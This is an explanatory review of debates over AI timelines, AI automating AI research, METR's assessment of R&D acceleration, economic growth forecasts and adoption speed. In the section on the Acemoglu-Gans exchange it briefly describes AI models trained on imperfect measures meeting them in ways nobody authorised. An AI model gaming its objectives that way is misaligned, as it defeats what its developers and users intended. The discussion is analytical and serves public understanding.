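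The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from ECI scores, and METR did not measure it directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of what researchers ask for, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would look very short even if it were a capable researcher. Anthropic, which has published much less data of this kind, may be well ahead of both companies.

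Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take two to three years at METR's rates. METR has found that horizons in other fields differ in length from those in software but also grow exponentially. If real work follows the same pattern, then around 2029 AI will be able to do the work that benchmarks suggest it can do now. Naam's more damaging claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Four months is a short period, but if the gap keeps widening, benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when AI can do the work.

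Benchmarks have tended to leave out judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks in METR's November update that require it. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, so companies have no equally good way to train a model to choose a research direction whose value may take a year to become clear. But Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 did as well as human experts at choosing promising research ideas. Those tasks had checkable answers, though, which may be why the model did so well.

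Many jobs also need far more than 80% reliability. In March the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. On the curve METR fits to its results, these imply a 99% horizon of about 44 seconds. This is only a rough estimate, because the curve fits very easy tasks poorly. Still, an AI that can often do a day's work may need someone to check almost everything it does. On tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers also rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes, according to Metavert.

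People who expect AGI soon can accept much of this, because they think AI first has to be good at AI research, not at most jobs. That research is largely programming, and many of its results are easy to check.

### AI that does AI research

An intelligence explosion would begin when AI took over the research that improves AI. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about one version, the software-only singularity, in which the supply of chips stays fixed but better AI uses them more efficiently to find better methods, which produce better AI again. Erdil describes an outcome in which ten years of progress might take six months.

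Whether AI progress accelerates depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much extra the next one requires. Suppose that each doubling of AI capability doubles the available research labour, but ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling would then take three-quarters as long as the one before, and an endless series of them would take only four times as long as the first, unless some other limit stopped it. If each doubling took 2.5 times as much research as the last, each would take 25% longer and progress would slow down.

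Experiments also need computing power. If the number of chips is fixed, and labour and chips contribute equally to research, doubling the labour raises total research by only 41%. A doubling that needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before it then takes 6% longer, so progress slows down instead of exploding. Whether the argument works therefore depends on fairly small changes in quantities that nobody has measured well.

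The best evidence on these quantities comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR put the rate of progress at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI's contribution accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplied the rate by about 1.7.

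Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people might draw from the assessment. He thinks it is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. He breaks the feedback loop into three links:

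- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate gain in capability led to a large gain in labour.
- More labour produces more research in total, even without more chips. A doubling of speed rules out the view, which he has seen economists endorse, that a shortage of computing power would prevent almost any gain. The shortage could still appear later. Some better methods may also work only in larger training runs, in which case researchers cannot discover them without more computing power.
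- More research produces better AI. Some recent progress came because improvements were easier to find than before, as with reinforcement learning, so Davidson thinks this link is slightly stronger too.

Six weeks before METR's assessment, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) presented four arguments against an imminent explosion, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* First, OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Second, because returns diminish, each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last. Third, for the same reason, faster progress would need exponentially more computing power and money. Fourth, there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating. In a follow-up, Naam argued that large teams of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

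METR's assessment is evidence against the last of the four, at least at Anthropic, though Naam considers it irresponsible of the company to withhold the data behind it. His argument about diminishing returns has held up better. Smith reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also found that progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress had become more expensive. Based on their model, new ideas in AI research seem to be getting harder to find. Progress can still accelerate as long as spending or AI labour grows fast enough, so rising costs alone do not rule out an explosion.

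Patel thinks AI will improve at AI research the way it did at mathematics. In the essay that Smith quotes, he argues that wherever people could check the answers and let AI practise thousands of times, AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research can be checked in the same way, and that AI already works at about ten times human speed. His argument is convincing for tasks such as making a program run faster, where a test gives the answer in minutes. It is less convincing for deciding which large experiment to run, because each attempt may tie up thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody can afford to run thousands of attempts for an AI to practise on.

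In the November debate, Kokotajlo gave a probability above 50%, and Erdil about 20%, that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil agrees that such a feedback loop is possible, but doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that it would continue through many successive improvements. They agreed that the difference isn't huge, and that either probability is high enough for the world to need a serious plan.

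Even without an explosion, Erdil expects change that is rapid by most standards. His median date for full automation is 2040, ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AI that only has to do desk work.

### Missing abilities

Erdil's dates used to be later. When Patel interviewed him in 2025, he expected AGI to take another three decades, partly because he thought AI models that reason step by step still lacked the practical intelligence that animals have. In a discussion with his colleague Matthew Barnett that Epoch AI published the same year, he said AI could recall obscure theorems but failed at simple puzzles. In one puzzle, a password was in one of 16 numbered files, and if any file was empty, all the lower-numbered ones were too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but models opened files at random. In another, a password worth $3 could be in any of ten files,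 and opening each file cost $1. Models played even though they could expect to lose money.

These failures are nearly two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. Erdil's broader argument was that progress in mathematics and programming had not brought similar progress in planning or common sense, and that no benchmark showed a clear upward trend in those abilities. Barnett replied that games, language and mathematics had all seemed difficult until computing power and suitable training together solved them. He thought only one or two major abilities were left. But the computing power used in AI had grown about a billionfold over the decade in which those three were solved. Erdil thought a further thousandfold increase by 2030 might be enough to solve only one more ability, which might not be the one that matters most for the economy.

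Physical skill may be harder still. People differ far more at chess than at walking, probably because natural selection has refined movement for hundreds of millions of years and has barely acted on chess ability. If so, the skills that people find effortless may be the hardest to reproduce in a machine, an idea known as Moravec's paradox. This matters much more for forecasts of full automation than for forecasts of AI that does only desk work.

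AI's ability to learn on the job affects both when advanced AI will arrive and how useful it will be. New employees improve for months as they get to know a firm's customers, habits and past mistakes, and current AI does this badly. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI is less productive because it lacks basic learning abilities, and that a model like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI can become an excellent AI researcher first.

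Kokotajlo agrees with him about the order. He expects that once AI has automated AI research, its remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more training data than a person does, will disappear fairly quickly. That can happen only if AI can do the research despite those weaknesses. If a good researcher has to learn from months of failed experiments, AI may need to be able to learn on the job before it can take over, and human researchers will have to work out how to give it that ability.

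Erdil himself expects some of the gaps to close soon. By next year, he expects AI to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game store, and to control robots that do simple chores, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. An unfamiliar game tests whether an AI can learn from experience, and folding laundry tests physical skill. If he is right about both and AI research still hasn't accelerated much, his later dates will look more plausible than Kokotajlo's.

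## How do estimates of AI's economic value range from almost nothing to explosive growth?

Two economists can agree on when AI will match professionals at desk work and still expect very different effects on the economy. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Most economists expect between 0.1 and 1.5 points, while most AI insiders expect between 3 and 30.

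Both groups have exceptions. One scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh adds 18 points. Ege Erdil led the work on GATE, the Epoch AI model which produced the figure of 30, but he doesn't expect growth like that within ten years.

The low forecasts agree partly because they share a method from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who published it in 2024 and again in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the European Central Bank applied it to Europe. The IMF's forecast and *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, also use his figure for how much automation will pay for itself.

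Some of the higher forecasts depend on one another too. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, got its 2.5 points by assuming that AI would add 1.5 points to productivity growth, a figure it took from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and from a 2023 forecast by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

| Forecast | Extra growth, points a year | Main assumption |
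|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | AI changes 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | Firms eventually automate 23% of the work that AI could do |
| IMF | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method, applied to Europe over five years |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | AI could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| BIS | 2.5 | AI adds 1.5 points to productivity growth for ten years, and investment rises in response |
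| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | Mental work becomes 30% more productive, and innovation speeds up |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 | AI can do every task within 20 years |
| GATE | 30 | The world invests enough in computing to automate most tasks within two decades |

These figures measure different things. Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity in the United States, Goldman Sachs's for output per unit of labour, and GATE's for world output. But switching measures might change a forecast by a factor of two, which wouldn't explain a 400-fold difference.

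### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI changes by the average saving on that work. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result from growth accounting. If a task makes up 5% of all costs and becomes 15% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.75% fewer resources, so productivity rises by about that much. He fills in the numbers in four steps:

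1. AI could do, or help with, 20% of the tasks in the US economy.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks, AI will save 27% of labour costs.
4. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the tasks, so the total saving on them is a little over 15%.

Multiplying the four numbers gives

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071,

a rise in productivity of 0.71% over the whole decade. A blog post, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), called a gain of 0.71 points plausible, but stressed that Acemoglu was predicting only a tenth of that each year.

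Acemoglu then lowers his estimate to about 0.55%, because the early evidence on savings comes from tasks that AI can learn easily. Anton Shenk explains the distinction between easy and hard tasks in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). An easy task, such as transcribing audio, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard task, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching teenagers, the right action depends on the context, and it may take a long time to learn whether it worked. Acemoglu expects AI to imitate average human performance on hard tasks, not exceed it. Korinek thinks that difficulty is a continuum and that AI will handle harder tasks as computing power grows.

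The second step is probably the weakest. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what language models can profitably do. The first step also assumes that the range of tasks AI can do will stay about the same for ten years. Someone who expects AI to match professionals at all desk work by 2035 would reject both numbers, even if they accepted the formula.

### Larger inputs and one-time gains

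Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) applies the same formula to their own reading of the evidence. According to Cunningham, their median result was 0.68 points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's. *What AI means for growth and jobs* (AlbaniaTech), by Aghion and his co-authors, gives the full range as 0.07 to 1.24 points, with Acemoglu's own figure at the bottom. Aghion and Bunel also used a second method, which compares AI with earlier technologies instead of analyzing tasks. AI would add 1.3 points a year if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, or 0.8 if it matched that of computers and the internet in the United States around 2000.

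A result like theirs doesn't require extreme inputs. Suppose AI can help with 60% of tasks, half of those are worth automating, the saving on labour is 40%, and labour makes up 57% of costs. The gain is then 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57, or 6.8% over ten years.

Adhikari (2026), in *AI Economics*, compares Acemoglu's inputs with data on how people use Anthropic's models. Both sources imply that AI affects work accounting for 18% to 20% of total wages. But laboratory experiments found that people work 1.2 to 1.6 times faster with AI, while the usage data implies nine to 12 times. Adhikari's result is 0.7 to 1.2 points a year, against 0.06 with Acemoglu's inputs, and he attributes the gap to the difference in speed. If the formula counts costs saved, speed can't explain the whole gap, because working ten times faster saves 90% of the time, only a little over three times Acemoglu's 27%. The rest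 must come from something else, such as the share of tasks that firms actually automate. The usage data also probably overstates the average saving, because people tend to bring AI the tasks it does well.

Even the larger inputs give only a one-time gain. Once firms use AI wherever it is profitable, costs stop falling and growth returns to its old rate. With a gain of 6.8%, an economy growing at 2% a year would grow at about 2.7% for ten years, then return to 2%. In the Penn Wharton projection, AI's contribution to growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Output is 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075, but growth is permanently higher by only 0.04 points, because faster-growing industries come to make up more of the economy.

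Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, compare this kind of one-time gain to the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was saturated. They contrast it with the microscope, which people keep using to make discoveries. After 50 years, a one-time gain of 6.8% leaves the economy 6.8% bigger than it would have been, while permanently raising annual growth from 2% to 3% leaves it 63% bigger.

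The 2023 forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek combines a direct gain in productivity with a gain from faster innovation. If mental work makes up 60% of the economy and becomes 30% more productive, output rises by 18% over ten years. They then add a lasting percentage point to annual growth, because the same workers also invent things. Together the two effects nearly double output in 20 years, whereas the forecast's baseline, an official US projection, implies a rise of about a third.

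Acemoglu's formula has no term for invention. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the paper, calls this its biggest problem and argues that even a mild change, such as research coming to rely more on computing, could double productivity growth. The formula also caps the total gain at 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years, which it would reach if AI could do every task at no cost, making the first three inputs all 100%. But the formula relies on Hulten's theorem, an approximation for small changes, so it is unsuited to an economy in which machines do nearly everything.

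### What explosive growth requires

*The Great Inflection?* (2023) is a debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the research scientist Tamay Besiroglu about what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, lasting at least a decade. Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance, and Clancy gave it 10% to 20%.

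The case for explosive growth begins with machines that can replace workers. Today, if a country doubles its machines and buildings but not its workers, output rises by only about a quarter, because there are no extra workers to use the equipment. If machines can do all the work, doubling them doubles output. Suppose every $100 of machines produces $40 of output a year, the economy reinvests half of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. Output then grows at 15% a year, and a shortage of workers never slows it. If the economy reinvests only a fifth of its output, roughly what rich countries invest now, growth is just 3%. Explosive growth therefore also requires people to invest far more, or machines to keep getting better or cheaper.

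They get better through new ideas, which are unusual because any number of people can use the same one at once. Economists often describe the production of ideas with an equation like this:

dQ/dt = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here Q is the stock of ideas, dQ/dt is the rate at which new ones appear, R is the resources that go into research, and q is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra resources help. Existing ideas make new ones easier to find if φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative.

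Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set λ to 1 and φ to −2, based on earlier research. With those values, research needs eight times the resources each time the stock of ideas doubles, just to keep ideas growing at the same rate. So for ideas to grow by 1% a year, research resources have to grow by 3% a year.

Population growth limits how fast R can keep rising when people do the research, but if machines do it, R can grow as fast as the economy. New ideas then raise productivity, and the extra output pays for more machines, which find more ideas. Besiroglu thinks earlier inventions such as electricity never set off this loop because they did not replace human labour well enough.

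Clancy replies that people have been automating work for more than a century while US growth has stayed near 2%. He explains this with a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose an invention requires many tasks, and machines take over 1% of them each year. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, which get 1% more labour. But if inventing also gets harder, so that each task takes 1% more hours every year, the two effects cancel and growth stays steady. Growth can explode only if machines take over tasks much faster than before, or take over all of them.

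Besiroglu agrees that one of these would probably have to happen, and he expects that it will. Past automation replaced small pieces of work, and engineers had to redesign factories around each new machine. He thinks a general AI could take over many tasks at once, and that companies can expand computing power far faster than they can train engineers. He estimates that the world will have enough computing power to automate 90% of tasks within a few decades of having enough to automate 20%. Much of this dispute is therefore about AI timelines. Clancy's argument works if AI learns new tasks no faster than earlier machines took them over, but the past century is a poor guide if AI learns most tasks within 20 years.

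### Two models in which growth explodes

Korinek and Suh's model, as Cunningham summarises it, ranks tasks by how much computing they require. AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is no limit to how demanding tasks can get, so people always have work that AI can't do. In the scenario with 18% growth, there is a limit, which AI reaches within 20 years. Wages then fall by about 85%, because a worker is paid no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same job. The model assumes that everyone still has a job.

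The 18% therefore depends on full automation, and the scenario includes no estimate of how likely that is. Acemoglu's figure depends on AI changing less than 5% of tasks. A reader could accept both results.

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) also calculates how fast automation happens. In the model, an imaginary planner chooses how much the world invests in chips and AI research to maximize consumption over time. The investment makes AI more capable, so AI takes over more tasks and output rises, which leaves the planner more to invest. With its standard settings, the model gives yearly growth of 30% by 2035.

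Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, were surprised by how early growth takes off in the model they helped to build. It can exceed 20% a year once AI is able to do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. They then added three obstacles:

- AI companies capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors don't know whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30% of tasks.
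- Workers who lose a task to AI never move to another one.

With all three in place, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and became explosive at around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's dates. Its standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, when OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest real commitments, was worth $500 billion. The sum is so large because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year and full automation would capture much of that. Even with the first two obstacles included, the planner would still spend about 15% of world output on AI. Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain the gap, and they admit investors may see something the model leaves out.

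Erdil has similar doubts. Cunningham quotes him as saying that "my timelines for that kind of growth are longer" and mentioning the model's uncertainty. GATE leaves out robotics, delays while firms adopt AI, and companies with market power, all of which could slow growth. It also leaves out growth in total factor productivity and the possibility of a software-only intelligence explosion, both of which could speed it up. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth will or won't happen.

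### Bottlenecks

Economists with low forecasts usually assume that the tasks AI can't do will limit the gains from the tasks it can do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks this assumption explains most of the disagreement between economists and people in AI.

A process with ten one-hour steps, done one after another, takes ten hours. If AI makes two of the steps instant, the process takes eight hours, so output rises by a factor of 10/8, or 1.25. If AI makes eight steps instant, output rises fivefold. Making a ninth step instant leaves only one hour of work and doubles output again, to ten times the original level.

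The general formula uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI does an unlimited amount of a share s of the tasks and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

When σ is 0.5, the outer exponent is 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − s), as in the ten-step process. This assumes that all tasks start out equally productive. If they don't, s is the tasks' share of total costs. As σ approaches zero, the slowest task alone determines output. If σ is 1 or more, no task is essential, and unlimited output in one task makes total output unlimited.

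| Share of tasks that AI makes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software in US output) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 1.10 times | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| One third (about half of all labour) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. At that value, unlimited free mental labour, which they count as a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. They cite research that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, but that is not quite the same quantity. GATE's standard setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6, which would make output 35 times larger if AI did 90% of tasks. Nobody has measured σ in an economy where machines do most of the thinking, so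 any value is a guess, and the table shows how much the forecasts depend on it.

The formula also leaves out what happens to the workers whose tasks AI takes over. If they all move to the remaining tasks and are just as productive there, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² when σ is 0.5. Automating 20% of tasks then raises output by 56%, and automating 90% raises it a hundredfold. Automating three-quarters raises it 16-fold, which lends some support to Besiroglu's claim that output could rise ten- or even hundredfold while a quarter of tasks stay out of AI's reach.

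These are still one-time gains, but a large enough gain can produce explosive growth while it lasts. Output that rises a hundredfold over 20 years grows by about 26% a year, but by less than 5% a year if the rise takes a century.

### Jones and Tonetti's model

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, combine bottlenecks with the feedback loop between ideas and machines. They begin with US data since 1950 and estimate that, in private business as a whole, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving a task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which keep improving. If automation had stopped in 1950 while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

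They had no official record of when each task became automated, so they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this a "heroic measurement", and their results are sensitive to it. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines' estimated advantage could fall from 3.6 points a year to as little as 0.1.

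Jones and Tonetti use the model to project growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the fast version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so that result means only that the model breaks down. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) updates the simulations, and growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

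Both versions use the same bottlenecks but differ in how strongly growth feeds back on itself. When output rises by 1%, the extra money for research eventually leads to better machines, which raise output again. In the slower version this second rise is 0.95%, so each round is a little smaller than the last, and growth speeds up very gradually towards a limit of 19% a year, far in the future. In the faster version the second rise is about 2%, so each round is bigger than the last and growth explodes.

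Jones and Tonetti also vary how many tasks machines can eventually do. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve, but if machines can do every task, growth explodes. At the slower speed, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would be weak evidence about which one the economy is on.

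The dates in the fast version are only illustrative, because it starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the real rate. Even the fast version bases its speed on the history of computers, so it can't show whether AI will automate work faster than any earlier technology has. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because its author expects automation earlier than in any of Jones's scenarios. This disagreement is again about timing, and someone could hold that view and still accept that bottlenecks exist.

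The history of computing is a good reason to take bottlenecks seriously. Jones notes that people now carry about 100 million times as many transistors in their pockets as in the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of US output has stayed at a few per cent, because prices fell about as fast as quantities rose. He argues that growth will speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which discusses his work, concludes that the effect on total growth may look modest for a couple of decades, but adds that AI could speed up research on diseases such as cancer. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

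### Acemoglu and Gans in October 2026

Acemoglu has kept his estimate low as AI has improved. In April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that widespread automation would come within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he told Fortune (2026) that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.55% over the next decade. He still expected firms to find it profitable to automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, and put the effect on GDP at 1% to 1.5%.

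In early October, Acemoglu posted a series of questions about AI on Twitter, and the economist Joshua Gans answered them. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects both sides. Acemoglu accepts that current models have impressive capabilities, but suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. Companies train models to score well on measures that can't capture everything people want, so the models may meet those measures in ways nobody authorised. He calls the result a "brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it. If he is right, AI will do worst on the hard tasks that his estimate already treats as mostly out of reach.

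Gans answers that AI can be both superintelligent and distorted, which AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about. He also disagrees with Acemoglu's approach, which he describes as keeping AI within safe domains and treating it more like a dangerous pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans thinks this would slow discovery and leave experiments to a few organisations, and that most people would not be using AI today if companies had followed such a rule. He would rather deal with harms as they appear, as societies do with people's faults. He admits he is biased, because he has an interest in an AI start-up that the rule would probably have stopped.

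Gans and Acemoglu don't argue about growth rates in these posts, but their disagreement affects the forecasts. A list of tasks that AI could do today leaves out the uses Gans wants to protect, which people will discover only by trying AI. The limits Acemoglu favours would leave fewer tasks open to AI, which would make his low estimate more likely to come true. His estimate also covers only ten years. In another of the October posts, he calls AI "potentially very important and transformative" and argues that democratic institutions should therefore decide its direction.

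## How quickly would capable AI be put to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI could matter as much as electricity and still take decades to change the economy. They made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to include major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to have most of its effect only after people and organisations have changed how they work, a slow process.

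This claim doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### From invention to reorganised work

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new method to an economic effect into four stages. The table is based on slides from a talk by Narayanan.

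| Stage | Example | What limits its speed | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | The language models behind chatbots | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas | Benchmarks |
| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably, including in the last awkward cases | Trials of how much the product helps |
| Early adoption | People building simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and safety concerns hold them back | Surveys |
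| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change | Economic statistics |

A model can be impressive long before anyone has made a reliable product from it. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts about Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, quotes their example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

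Rare failures are especially slow to rule out. To be 95% sure that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000, a hospital would have to watch about 30,000 cases without seeing a fatal mistake. At 50 cases a day, that takes 600 days, and the hospital might have to start again with each new version of the software.

Slow adoption can also slow invention. AlphaZero, a chess program, became better than any human after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades to develop because their developers had to learn from real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of the economy to be like driving. A lot of valuable knowledge is a trade secret or exists only in employees' heads, so developers can't collect it from the internet.

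The law also limits how AI is used in medicine. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices, and a licensing law can require a human signature no matter how accurate the AI is. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but that includes tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

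Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan adds that the reason doesn't seem to be that anyone has found an ability at which radiologists still beat AI.

Adaptation takes longest, and electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Some organisations wait even longer. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

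Even successful adoption may achieve little if AI speeds up a part of a job that isn't the bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor find that earlier software has usually already sped up the parts AI is good at, and that regulation often holds the work back. In law, competition can also cancel the gains, because neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both can draft twice as many motions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to remain in control of AI and think safety concerns should limit how fast organisations adopt it. Their forecast of a delay is therefore partly a recommendation, which governments or companies could decide not to follow.

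### Reasons to expect faster adoption

AI is software, so a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. Epoch AI concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, generative AI, which produces text or images, reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet did.

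People can access today's AI instantly, but access is only part of diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a personal computer cost far more than a chatbot, and that someone who tries a chatbot once counts as an adopter. They accept that instant access probably made diffusion slightly faster, but think it feels dramatically faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new ability as soon as they hear of it.

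Investment in AI is also unusually large. Companies worldwide more than doubled it in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Some of the industry's money goes directly into helping businesses adopt AI. OpenAI, for example, sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. This can reduce the months a firm spends connecting AI to its own systems, but it does little about legal barriers such as licensing laws.

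AI may also help with its own adoption. Today's models can already write the code that links them to a company's old databases. *Lab vs. Life* raises the more ambitious possibility that AI could adapt itself to a job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to restructure jobs around them. That would require AI to learn how a particular firm works, which current models do badly.

The idea of a drop-in worker also assumes a more capable AI. Such an AI would read the shared files, join the calls and take instructions from a manager, so a firm would need to reorganise no more than it does for a new employee. Factory owners had no equivalent when they installed electric motors. But Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. A drop-in worker would shorten most of the delays in the table, but those caused by liability and licensing would remain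 because they depend on law.

Competition could also speed up adoption. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that start-ups, countries with few rules, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete everyone else. This is plausible in software or marketing, where anyone can start a firm, but less so in hospitals, where new competitors need the same licences as existing ones.

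The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a person can do, but better. The answer may well determine what the economy eventually looks like, but not how long the change takes, as radiology shows. The similarly titled *AI is not normal technology* makes a better objection, which is that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep behaving like past technologies. A drop-in AI worker could still arrive after ten years of ordinary diffusion.

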